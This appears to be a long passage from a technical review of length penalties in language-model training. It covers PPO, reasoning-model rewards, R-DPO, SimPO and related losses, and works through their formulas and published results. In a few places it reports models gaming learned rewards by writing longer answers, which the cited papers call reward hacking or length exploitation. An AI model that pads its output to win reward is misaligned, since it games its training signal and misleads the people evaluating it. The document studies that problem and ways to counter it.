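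The failures on WebGPT and Stack are harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues excluded runs in which the reward did not rise during training, and they took the failures as a sign of how much PPO depends on length. That fits WebGPT, where little of the reward gain remained between answers of similar length, but it fits Stack less well, because about half remained there. The strength of the penalty does not explain the pattern either, since the penalty, measured in standard deviations of reward per token, was strongest on RLCD, where it worked, and weakest on Stack, where it failed.

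Singhal and colleagues did limited tuning. They report one penalty setting per dataset and note that other values of $N$ gave similar patterns. They also tried variants, such as a penalty that starts only past a length threshold, and these had similar convergence failures. They do not report a joint search over $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Standard PPO, which has $\alpha = 0$, converged on both datasets, so a small enough penalty should also converge. It is unknown whether any penalty strong enough to shorten the answers would also have let the policy learn. In *ODIN*, which used a different dataset and model, training with a constant penalty succeeded and improved the Pareto front.

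In the runs that converged, answer length changed a lot, but the source of the reward gain stayed about the same. With high KL, the share of the gain that remained when comparing answers of similar length went from 53.4% to 56.5% on Stack and from 27.2% to 19.1% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues saw similar patterns for the other controls.

### Penalties on correct reasoning

Length penalties have since become common in training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Their reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct, which a program can check. Such a reward involves no learned reward model to exploit, but without a penalty, extra tokens don't lower it, and the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Accuracy is also a cleaner measure of quality than a judge's win rate.

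*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) gives the plain version:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\} - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the answers hardly get shorter, and if it is too large, the model can collapse into very short wrong answers. The reason is visible in the expected reward. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and a problem takes 4,000 tokens to work through, after which the model is right 30% of the time. The expected reward is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$. Giving up at once earns about zero, which is better. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this early stopping as a strong local optimum and argues that no single penalty suits problems that need very different amounts of reasoning. It considers discounting, where a reward is worth less the later it arrives, a milder alternative.

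A common remedy is to penalize only the correct answers, as in the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma\,|y| & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the problem above now has an expected reward of $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, so working through it is better than giving up. The Short-RL method from Yuan and colleagues' *Shorten after you're right* (Findings of ACL 2026) follows this rule. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues' experiments show the method can make training more stable, but that why it resists collapse is still an open question. The expected-reward calculation partly explains this resistance, but it does not describe how training moves from one policy to another.

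Penalizing only correct answers still lets the policy trade accuracy for brevity. If the model halved its reasoning on that problem to 2,000 tokens, the reward for a correct answer would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, so the expected reward would stay the same even if accuracy fell from 30% to 22.5%. With $\gamma$ ten times smaller, the break-even accuracy would be about 29.4%, so $\gamma$ matters as much here as $\alpha$ does with a reward model.

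*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that mixing the penalty into the correctness reward often lowers performance, and it identifies two further problems with doing so. First, wrong answers have a length term of zero, and GRPO compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are correct, with length terms of −0.1 and −0.4, the group's average length term is about −0.06. Even the shorter correct answer has a length term below that average, which weakens the signal that the answer was right. Second, hard questions need more tokens, so correct answers to them lose more reward. At $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct answer of 500 tokens loses 0.05 and one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.8.

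### Adapting the penalty to the problem

Arora and Zanette (2025) addressed differences in difficulty by measuring length relative to other answers to the same prompt. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives their reward as

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)}\right)\right)$$

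where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to prompt $x$, estimated during training. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. As long as $\alpha$ is at most 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however long it is. The scheme has no natural stopping point, though. As answers get shorter, the mean falls with them, and the shortest answers continue to earn the most.

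The blog post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes training Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on about 2,400 mathematics problems with this reward. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the reasoning got shorter, and accuracy held up on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The accuracy result is weak evidence, because the model answered each problem only once at each checkpoint, and with an accuracy near 65%, chance alone moves the score by about nine points. The post also reports difficulty shortening the reasoning further without a collapse in the model's abilities, and more shortcuts by the penalized model on other tasks.

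*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that normalizing by prompt makes the reward insensitive to the actual number of tokens, which makes the trade-off between length and accuracy hard to control. It instead proposes a curved reward for length, $1 + \alpha/|y|^{\gamma}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. With invented values of $\alpha = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, cutting an answer from 200 tokens to 100 raises this term from 1.5 to 2.0, while cutting one from 2,100 to 2,000 raises it by only about 0.002. The incentive to be brief is therefore strong on easy questions and almost absent on hard ones. The term also gives little incentive to remove padding from an answer that is already very long.

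Other methods change the coefficient during training. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one that adjusts it according to the model's current accuracy, another that applies the penalty only after the model reaches a target accuracy, and a third, DAPO, that penalizes answers only past a set length. *LEASH* (2026) sets a target length and lets the coefficient follow from it. In the usual form of this approach, training maximizes the reward subject to a limit $L$ on mean length, and after each step updates the penalty by

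$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha + \eta\,(\overline{|y|} - L)\big)$$

where $\overline{|y|}$ is the mean length of recent answers and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty grows when answers exceed the target and shrinks when they fall short. *LEASH* reports reasoning 60% shorter on average on two small models, across mathematics, coding and instruction following, with competitive performance. The 60% does not show how much the adjustment adds over a fixed penalty tuned to the same length. For a comparison of methods at matched length, however, a rule like this one is convenient, because researchers set the length directly instead of searching for the $\alpha$ that produces it.

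### What else shortens the reasoning

When a model trained with a length penalty writes less, the penalty may not be the only cause. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that output length often rises and then falls during reinforcement learning, and that models trained with a short context limit may learn to produce short outputs even without a penalty. A run with the same context limit and number of steps but no penalty would separate the penalty's effect from these.

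A length limit can act as a length penalty. *DLER* (2025) studied training that gave no reward to answers over a length limit. On some prompts, all 16 sampled answers scored zero or all 16 scored one, so GRPO could not learn from them which answers to prefer. The prompts with perfect scores were mostly easy ones that the model could solve briefly, and they pulled the model towards short answers in general. One run settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. Filtering out prompts that were too easy or too hard let the model use more of the allowed length. In those runs, length first fell quickly and later rose, so a comparison of two methods also depends on when training stops.

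The plain penalty can still work well when the task suits it. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B to judge whether stories contain plot holes. They divided each answer's length by the maximum, subtracted half the result from the reward, and gave no reward to answers cut off at the limit. The penalty made the model's answers more accurate and shorter. Combining it with a method that replaces some of the written reasoning with internal states improved both again. The researchers expected a penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing, where length is part of the task. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also scales its penalty by the maximum length, with a tunable strength.

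The penalty also matters when a reasoning model trains on general requests. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) tracked the lengths of the reasoning and the final answer separately. Without a penalty, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the final answer grew rapidly, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. With the penalty, the two parts grew together and the final answers were shorter. The comparison measures only length, so it does not show that the shorter answers were better. Singhal and colleagues saw the same length exploitation in PPO.

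### DeepSeek's use of a length penalty

According to a summary by the blogger syhya (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used a length penalty when training its open model DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning and agent tasks. The reward for these tasks also included a rule-based score for the outcome and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, syhya mentions only a reward model that grades answers against a rubric for each prompt, with no length penalty, even though length exploitation usually arises with learned rewards.

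DeepSeek also released an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, trained "exclusively on reasoning data with a reduced length penalty during RL" (technical report, quoted in Willison, *DeepSeek-V3.2*). DeepSeek (2025) recommends the standard model for everyday use and says Speciale is better on complex tasks but uses more tokens. On AIME 2025, the standard model scored 93.1% and Speciale 96.0%, a difference of about one problem out of 30. That difference can't be attributed to the weaker penalty alone, because Speciale's training also used only reasoning data and added a dataset and a reward method from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematical proofs.

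## A length term inside the preference loss

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and never scores the policy's own answers, so there is no reward during training from which to subtract a per-token penalty. Park and colleagues instead put the penalty in the loss, which gives R-DPO.

### From the penalized reward to R-DPO

They start from reinforcement learning with a length penalty, whose best policy weights each answer by $\exp\big((r-\alpha|y|)/\beta\big)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

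$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is the equation behind DPO with one extra piece, $\alpha|y|$. Park and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and insert the expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO, but the lengths do not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

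The labels reflect $r$, including any preference the labellers have for length. The policy should maximize $r - \alpha|y|$, so its implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ already has the length penalty subtracted. The loss therefore has to add $\alpha|y|$ back before comparing the implicit reward with the labels.

R-DPO thus applies the simple per-token penalty in offline training, and $\alpha$ is the same coefficient, in reward per token. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, R-DPO and PPO with the same penalty would reach the same policy. The derivation also works for any other penalty that a program can compute from the answer.

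In practice, PPO with a length penalty and R-DPO can still give very different results. PPO samples answers from the current policy and applies a penalty that grows with their length. R-DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset. Its length term has no effect when both answers in a pair are the same length, and the pairs contain little or no evidence about lengths that the policy reaches only after training. With a large $\alpha$, Park and colleagues' implicit reward fell with length on the training pairs but still rose with length on the trained policies' own answers. PPO also lets developers watch answer length at every step and adjust $\alpha$, while with R-DPO they have to stop and sample answers to see how long they have become.

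### Why the sign is a plus

The length term $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ should be added, even though adding it looks like a reward for longer preferred answers. At least one survey gets the sign wrong. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same penalized objective but subtracts the term, both in its table of losses and in its equation for the method. With the minus sign, the loss corresponds to a policy that maximizes $r + \alpha|y|$, so anyone who copied the printed formula with a positive $\alpha$ would be training for longer answers.

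The gradient shows how the plus sign discourages length. It pushes the policy towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and it multiplies the push for each pair by a weight

$$w = \sigma\big(-(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|))\big)$$

where $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the preference margin, the lead that the policy already gives to the preferred answer. Suppose $m$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens, so that the length term is 1 or −1.

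| Preferred answer | Weight in DPO | Weight in R-DPO | Weight with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Same length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100 tokens shorter | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

In R-DPO, the pair counts less than half as much as in DPO when the longer answer is preferred, and nearly twice as much when the shorter one is. Park and colleagues describe the length term as a learning rate for each example. The weight never turns negative, so the policy still learns from longer winners, but it stops learning from them at a smaller preference margin than in DPO.

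The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ in length. In the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the lengths of both preferred and rejected answers have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 104 tokens, and $\alpha = 0.01$ would typically shift the argument of the logistic function by about 1. The lengths of the Reddit summaries have a standard deviation of only about 14 tokens, so the same shift would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.05.

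### Park and colleagues' experiments

Park and colleagues used those values to show the effect on length. They trained Pythia 2.8B for one epoch on each dataset, with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. On the dialogues they set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.005 and 0.01. They sampled 256 answers from each policy and had GPT-4 compare them, in random order, with the preferred answers in the dataset.

For the summaries, the paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and as 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller values are more plausible, since at 0.5 an ordinary difference in length would shift the logistic function's argument by about 10 and outweigh the labels.

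At equal $\beta$, the length term made answers much shorter and hardly changed the win rates, which rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries. Neither change was statistically significant. With 256 answers, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain or loss. A judge that favors long answers would probably score the shorter ones lower, which makes the nearly unchanged win rates somewhat more encouraging.

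The gains are larger when runs are compared at equal length. R-DPO runs with a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of plain DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and close to 15% on the summaries. Both differences were significant. The length term had also let the R-DPO policies move further from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence, without writing longer answers.

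Park and colleagues also tracked one pair of runs on the dialogues over two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$. With the length term, the win rate kept improving while length barely changed. The final policy won more often than plain DPO's, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the answer length. They suggest that plain DPO first learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn harder features of quality. Comparing final checkpoints favors R-DPO a little, though, because a developer could have stopped plain DPO at its early peak.

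A smaller experiment used Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and UltraFeedback, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that a model grades from 1 to 10, R-DPO scored 6.50 with answers averaging 269 tokens, and DPO scored 6.48 with 276. The SFT model averaged 252 tokens, so DPO added only 24, leaving little for the length term to remove.

All of these comparisons use DPO as the baseline, with no length term and at most a larger $\beta$. A large $\beta$ limits length by keeping the policy close to the SFT model in every respect. R-DPO's gains over this baseline show that a length penalty with a looser $\beta$ works better than a tight $\beta$ alone. They don't show how R-DPO compares with PPO under the same penalty, or with dividing the log-likelihood by length. Because R-DPO is itself the simple penalty, its gains are not evidence that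 a more elaborate fix is worthwhile.

### Repeated rounds on fresh answers

One way to avoid relying on the fixed dataset is to collect new pairs as the policy changes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained openchat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. The first round used existing answers and no length term, because it would bring answers to about the length of the top models on AlpacaEval anyway. In each later round, they sampled two answers per prompt from the latest model, had a 34-billion-parameter reward model pick the better one, and trained with the R-DPO loss, using the latest model as the reference and setting $\alpha$ to 0.02.

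The table gives the results on AlpacaEval, which measures length in characters.

| | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1 (no length term) | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Three rounds without a length term | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

Without the length term, answers grew over successive rounds to nearly three times the length of those from the baseline model, GPT-4 Preview. The raw win rate rose with answer length, and the penalized model came out ahead only on the length-controlled win rate. The penalized model's length-controlled rate is more reliable, because its answers were almost exactly as long as the baseline's and needed little correction. The unpenalized model's rate of 45.5% is an estimate of how a very wordy model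 would score at a length it seldom writes.

The unpenalized control was reasonably well tuned. Liu and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for it and reused the best one in the penalized version, which if anything favors the control. They report no search over $\alpha$, so a better setting may exist. Results on other tests were less clear. The penalized model scored highest on MT-Bench, at 7.02 against 6.41 for the unpenalized rounds and 6.50 for a single round of DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the single round of DPO did best, with 22.1% against 20.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 66.4% after round 2. Round 2 introduced both the length term and training on the model's own answers, and either could be the cause.

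Answers also became longer again when Liu and colleagues used the reward model to choose among several answers from the final policy. With 64 answers to choose from, the selected ones averaged 2,340 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 61.6%. This selection has no length term, so any preference for length in the reward model directly affects which answer is chosen.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a similar change of method for a company's model. DPO had raised the model's average answer length on one benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers also tried rebalancing the pairs towards shorter preferred answers, but settled on GRPO with a larger KL coefficient and a penalty based on an answer's length relative to another model's answer to the same prompt. This brought the average down to 1,220 tokens. Because they changed the algorithm, the penalty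 and the KL coefficient together, the reduction can't be attributed to sampling alone.

### Later losses and a tuned R-DPO

The value of $\alpha$ varies so much between papers that one borrowed from another paper is a poor baseline. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) searched for the best setting of each method it compared and chose $\alpha = 0.003$ for R-DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) first tried 0.02, which they describe as the published value. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the SFT model's answers, so they reduced $\alpha$ to 0.005.

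Their own method, BA-DPO, adds a term in the same place and with the same sign as R-DPO's:

$$\theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has some declared attribute and 0 otherwise. For length, an answer has the attribute if it contains at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. The coefficient $\theta$ measures how strongly annotators favor the attribute, and training fits it along with the policy. One version fits a single $\theta$ and another adds a correction for each annotator, but they produce nearly the same policy because the annotator's identity is not an input to the policy.

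Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone cannot determine the coefficient, so learning it does not remove the need for tuning. If every annotator favors long answers equally, the data look the same whether length is a shared bias or a real part of quality. In their experiments, $\theta$ settled at the same value whether it started at zero or at an estimate from the labels. However, other values, with a matching change in the policy, would fit the votes equally well. The same ambiguity applies to R-DPO, where no amount of preference data can determine the right $\alpha$.

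They compared the methods on MultiPref, a set of about 31,000 judgments by 227 human annotators, using Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. The "gap" in the table is the policy's accuracy in predicting held-out human labels on pairs that count as different in length under the 1.5 rule, minus its accuracy on other pairs. The last column is the score from a separate reward model used as a judge.

| | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B | Judge score, 8B |
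|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 289 | – | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| BA-DPO, single $\theta$ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |

R-DPO removed 77% of the length that DPO had added to the small model's answers and 89% for the larger model, while BA-DPO removed about half. Ferrara and colleagues argue that R-DPO overcorrected. They interpret its negative gap as a sign that it reversed the length bias, so that the policy came to prefer shorter answers.

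That reading is doubtful, because a length-neutral policy could also have a negative gap. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 in log-odds on quality, annotators add 1 to whichever answer is longer, and the longer answer is better half the time. A length-neutral policy then agrees with the labels 73% of the time when lengths are similar. When lengths differ, it agrees 88% of the time if the longer answer is better and 50% if it is worse, which averages to 69%. The gap is −0.04, the same as R-DPO's. These assumptions are rough, but the longer answer wins at log-odds of 0.99 in MultiPref, so a bias of that size is possible.

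The judge scores don't separate the methods either. For the 8B model, the scores mostly follow length, and the answers of BA-DPO and R-DPO differ by 27 tokens. Plain DPO is R-DPO with $\alpha = 0$, so a straight line between their results gives a rough estimate of how R-DPO would score with a weaker penalty. At BA-DPO's length, the line gives a score of 6.07, and BA-DPO scored 6.10. A weaker R-DPO penalty might have done just as well, though real runs need not fall on a straight line. Sweeping $\alpha$ would settle this, but the main comparison tests only one value for R-DPO. For the 0.5B model, the judge scores of DPO and both length fixes are within noise of one another.

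SamPO, the remaining method in the table, down-samples tokens to balance the preferred and rejected answers, so a longer answer doesn't contribute more terms to the implicit reward (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). It doesn't change the labels, so any preference for length in them still reaches the policy. That may be why SamPO's answers were 36 tokens longer than DPO's with the small model and about the same length with the larger one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* attributes DPO's length bias to the gradient and gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the end of the shorter one.

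Papers on other recent losses report gains without comparing them with a length penalty. *AdaDPO* (2026) modifies the DPO loss to balance its gradients and compares the modified loss with plain DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. The modified loss produced shorter answers on AlpacaEval in 12 of them and a higher length-controlled win rate in 13, but a higher raw win rate in only 9. Testing all 16 is fairer than reporting one favourable setting, but a length penalty with a small $\alpha$ might have brought the same improvement.

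*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss called LMPO. It divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length and subtracts a margin that depends on the probabilities of both answers, rescaled by their lengths. The paper compares LMPO with six other losses, but not with R-DPO. The closest competitor was SimPO, which also divides by length but uses a fixed margin.

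| Model | LMPO: length-controlled win rate, characters | SimPO: length-controlled win rate, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 20.9%, 1,351 | 17.7%, 1,803 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 29.8%, 1,881 | 29.7%, 2,350 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 21.3%, 1,601 | 21.6%, 1,818 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 43.7%, 1,791 | 43.9%, 1,788 |

The extra margin shortened Mistral's answers by 20–25% while keeping the length-controlled win rate at least as high. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, it changed neither. On Arena-Hard, the base Llama model trained with LMPO averaged 1,114 tokens, compared with 877 for SimPO and 521 for the SFT model. These were the longest answers of any method tested there, even though LMPO's loss is designed to control length. Most of what LMPO achieves on the Llama models therefore seems to come from dividing by length, which SimPO also does.

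## Dividing likelihood by length

R-DPO penalizes every token, and developers have to choose the size of the penalty. The other simple control, length normalization, divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the preference loss compares averages instead of totals and there is no penalty to set. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) built a new loss on this idea and reported that it beat both DPO and R-DPO with little length exploitation.

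### The SimPO loss

A language model gives each token a probability below one, so each token's log-probability is negative and an answer's total falls as tokens accumulate. DPO offsets much of this by subtracting the reference model's total. What remains is still a sum over tokens, though, and its size tends to grow with length. SimPO uses the policy's average log-probability per token and drops the reference model:

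$$\bar\ell_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability, and $y_w$, $y_l$, $|y|$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as in the earlier losses. Because there is no reference model to stay close to, $\beta$ only scales the reward. The loss treats the pair as tied when the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other's by exactly the target margin $\gamma$.

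Dropping the reference model cut run time by roughly 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a plain DPO implementation. It also removes the term that holds the policy near the SFT model, so SimPO relies on a small learning rate and varied training data to prevent drift. SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies an average instead of a sum, so its values are much larger than in DPO. For 200-token answers, $\beta = 2$ on the average has the same effect as $\beta = 0.01$ on the sum.

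### Two answers of 50 and 200 tokens

Suppose answer A has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and answer B has 200 tokens with an average of −0.5. Their total log-probabilities are −40 and −100, so A ranks higher by total and B ranks higher by average.

The weight on the pair's gradient depends on which answer the labeller preferred. The table gives this weight with $\beta = 0.02$ for the sum and $\beta = 2$ for the average, which are equivalent for a 100-token answer.

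| | Sum | Average, $\gamma = 0$ | Average, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller prefers B (200 tokens) | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Labeller prefers A (50 tokens) | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

If the labeller prefers B, the summed loss treats the pair as badly misranked only because B is long. It pushes up the log-probability of each of B's tokens with a strength of 0.77 × 0.02, or about 0.015, and pushes down that of each of A's tokens equally. B has four times as many tokens, so it receives four times the total push. Meng and colleagues argue that this forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences. If the loss uses average log-probabilities and no margin, the push is 0.0035 on each of B's tokens and 0.014 on each of A's, so both answers receive the same total.

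In DPO, summing over tokens can instead favor the longer answer, because the terms are log-ratios, which can be positive. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.04 in A (50 tokens) and by 0.02 in B (200 tokens), relative to the reference model. The sums are 2 and 4, so B scores higher, although the policy has moved further towards A per token.

### SimPO against DPO and R-DPO

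Meng and colleagues compared the losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups. In the base setup, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on example answers and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the instruct setup, they started from a released instruction-tuned model, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate and the mean length in characters.

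| | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4%, 6.2%, 914 | 17.1%, 14.7%, 1,676 | 6.2%, 4.6%, 1,082 | 26.0%, 25.3%, 1,920 |
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5%, 1,477 | 26.8%, 24.9%, 1,808 | 18.2%, 15.5%, 1,585 | 40.3%, 37.9%, 1,883 |
| R-DPO | 17.4%, 12.8%, 1,335 | 27.3%, 24.5%, 1,784 | 17.6%, 14.4%, 1,529 | 41.1%, 37.8%, 1,854 |
| SimPO | 21.5%, 20.8%, 1,868 | 32.1%, 34.8%, 2,193 | 22.0%, 20.3%, 1,795 | 44.7%, 40.5%, 1,825 |

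SimPO's length-controlled win rate is 3.6 to 4.8 points above the better of the other two methods in every column, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points. SimPO's answers are 17–40% longer than R-DPO's in every column but the last, where the lengths are nearly equal. In that column, SimPO leads R-DPO by 3.6 points on the length-controlled win rate and 2.7 on the raw one. On Arena-Hard, the three methods score 32.6% to 33.8%, well within one another's confidence intervals.

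The tuning was more even than in most such comparisons, but not fully equal. Each method had its own search over four learning rates, which together with the loss-specific settings gave 12 combinations for DPO and 48 each for R-DPO and SimPO. At this noise level, picking the best of 48 equally good runs instead of 12 would add less than a point, too little to explain the lead over DPO. The range of R-DPO's search is a bigger concern. It covered $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1.0, while later papers settled on tuned values of 0.003 and 0.005. A penalty that strong should have made answers much shorter, but R-DPO's were only 1–10% shorter than DPO's, so Meng and colleagues may have scaled $\alpha$ differently. Either way, their result isn't a test against a well-tuned length penalty.

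When the Llama 3 instruct data was later relabelled with a stronger reward model, SimPO matched DPO's raw win rate of 47.5% with answers 11% shorter. Its length-controlled win rate was 53.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO. This run used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, a setting outside the original hyperparameter search. It also cut accuracy on one test of school mathematics from 78.5% to 57.4%. Halving the learning rate kept accuracy at 77.0% but lowered the length-controlled win rate to 44.6%. DPO also lost mathematical accuracy on this data.

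Other groups report mixed results for SimPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* searches up to 32 settings for SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and reports an average score over eleven benchmarks of 62.4 for SimPO and 63.4 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares the methods on Arena-Hard. Starting from an SFT model, SimPO won 47.0% of comparisons and averaged 796 tokens per answer, DPO won 38.5% and averaged 921, and R-DPO won 28.7% and averaged 731. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, all three won 54–55% and averaged 505 to 533 tokens. SimPO's advantage may be largest when the starting model is weak.

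### Removing the division

To test the effect of dividing by length, Meng and colleagues trained SimPO without the division, and separately with the margin set to zero. Each cell again gives the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate and the mean length in characters.

| | SimPO | Without the division | With $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 21.5%, 20.8%, 1,868 | 11.9%, 13.2%, 2,345 | 16.8%, 14.3%, not reported |
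| Mistral, instruct | 32.1%, 34.8%, 2,193 | 19.1%, 19.7%, 2,067 | 30.9%, 34.2%, not reported |

Removing the division did far more harm than removing the margin. Both models trained without the division scored below DPO on the length-controlled win rate, and Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in those models' answers. Both models trained with $\gamma = 0$ stayed above DPO. Without the division, answers were longer in both setups on Arena-Hard, but on AlpacaEval they were 26% longer in the base setup and 6% shorter in the instruct setup.

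A rerun suggests that Meng and colleagues' ablation exaggerates how much quality SimPO loses without the division by length. *AlphaDPO* (2024) also trained SimPO without the division on the instruct models. Mistral's length-controlled win rate was 30.5%, compared with 19.1% in Meng and colleagues' ablation and 32.1% for their full method. Llama 3 reached 42.4%, against 44.7% for the full method. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports identical figures, so it doesn't count as another replication.

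The choice of $\beta$ could explain the discrepancy. Meng and colleagues list tuned settings for SimPO but none for the version without division by length. If they kept $\beta$ at 2.5, it would have multiplied total log-likelihoods instead of per-token averages, making reward differences far larger. The gradient would then be close to zero for most pairs that the policy already ranked correctly and close to its maximum for the rest. A fair ablation would tune $\beta$ separately for the version without division.

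### Why answers can still grow

Dividing by length removes a mechanical link between the loss and the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for SimPO with the division, about the same as for the SFT model. SimPO also learned to score preferred answers above rejected ones whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter. Without the division, it got the order wrong when the preferred answer was shorter.

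But the loss doesn't penalize length, so a policy can still learn to write more if the preferred answers are longer or more detailed. Averaging can even favor padding. Answer A from the example has 50 tokens at −0.8 each. Adding 50 tokens of easily predicted stock phrases, at −0.1 each, lowers the total from −40 to −45 but raises the average from −0.80 to −0.45.

SimPO doubled the length of the base Mistral model's answers and lengthened the base Llama model's by 66%. In three of the four setups, its answers were 13–26% longer than DPO's, although DPO's log-probabilities correlate more strongly with length. SimPO shortened answers only on the instruction-tuned Llama model, where they were 5% shorter than the SFT model's and 3% shorter than DPO's.

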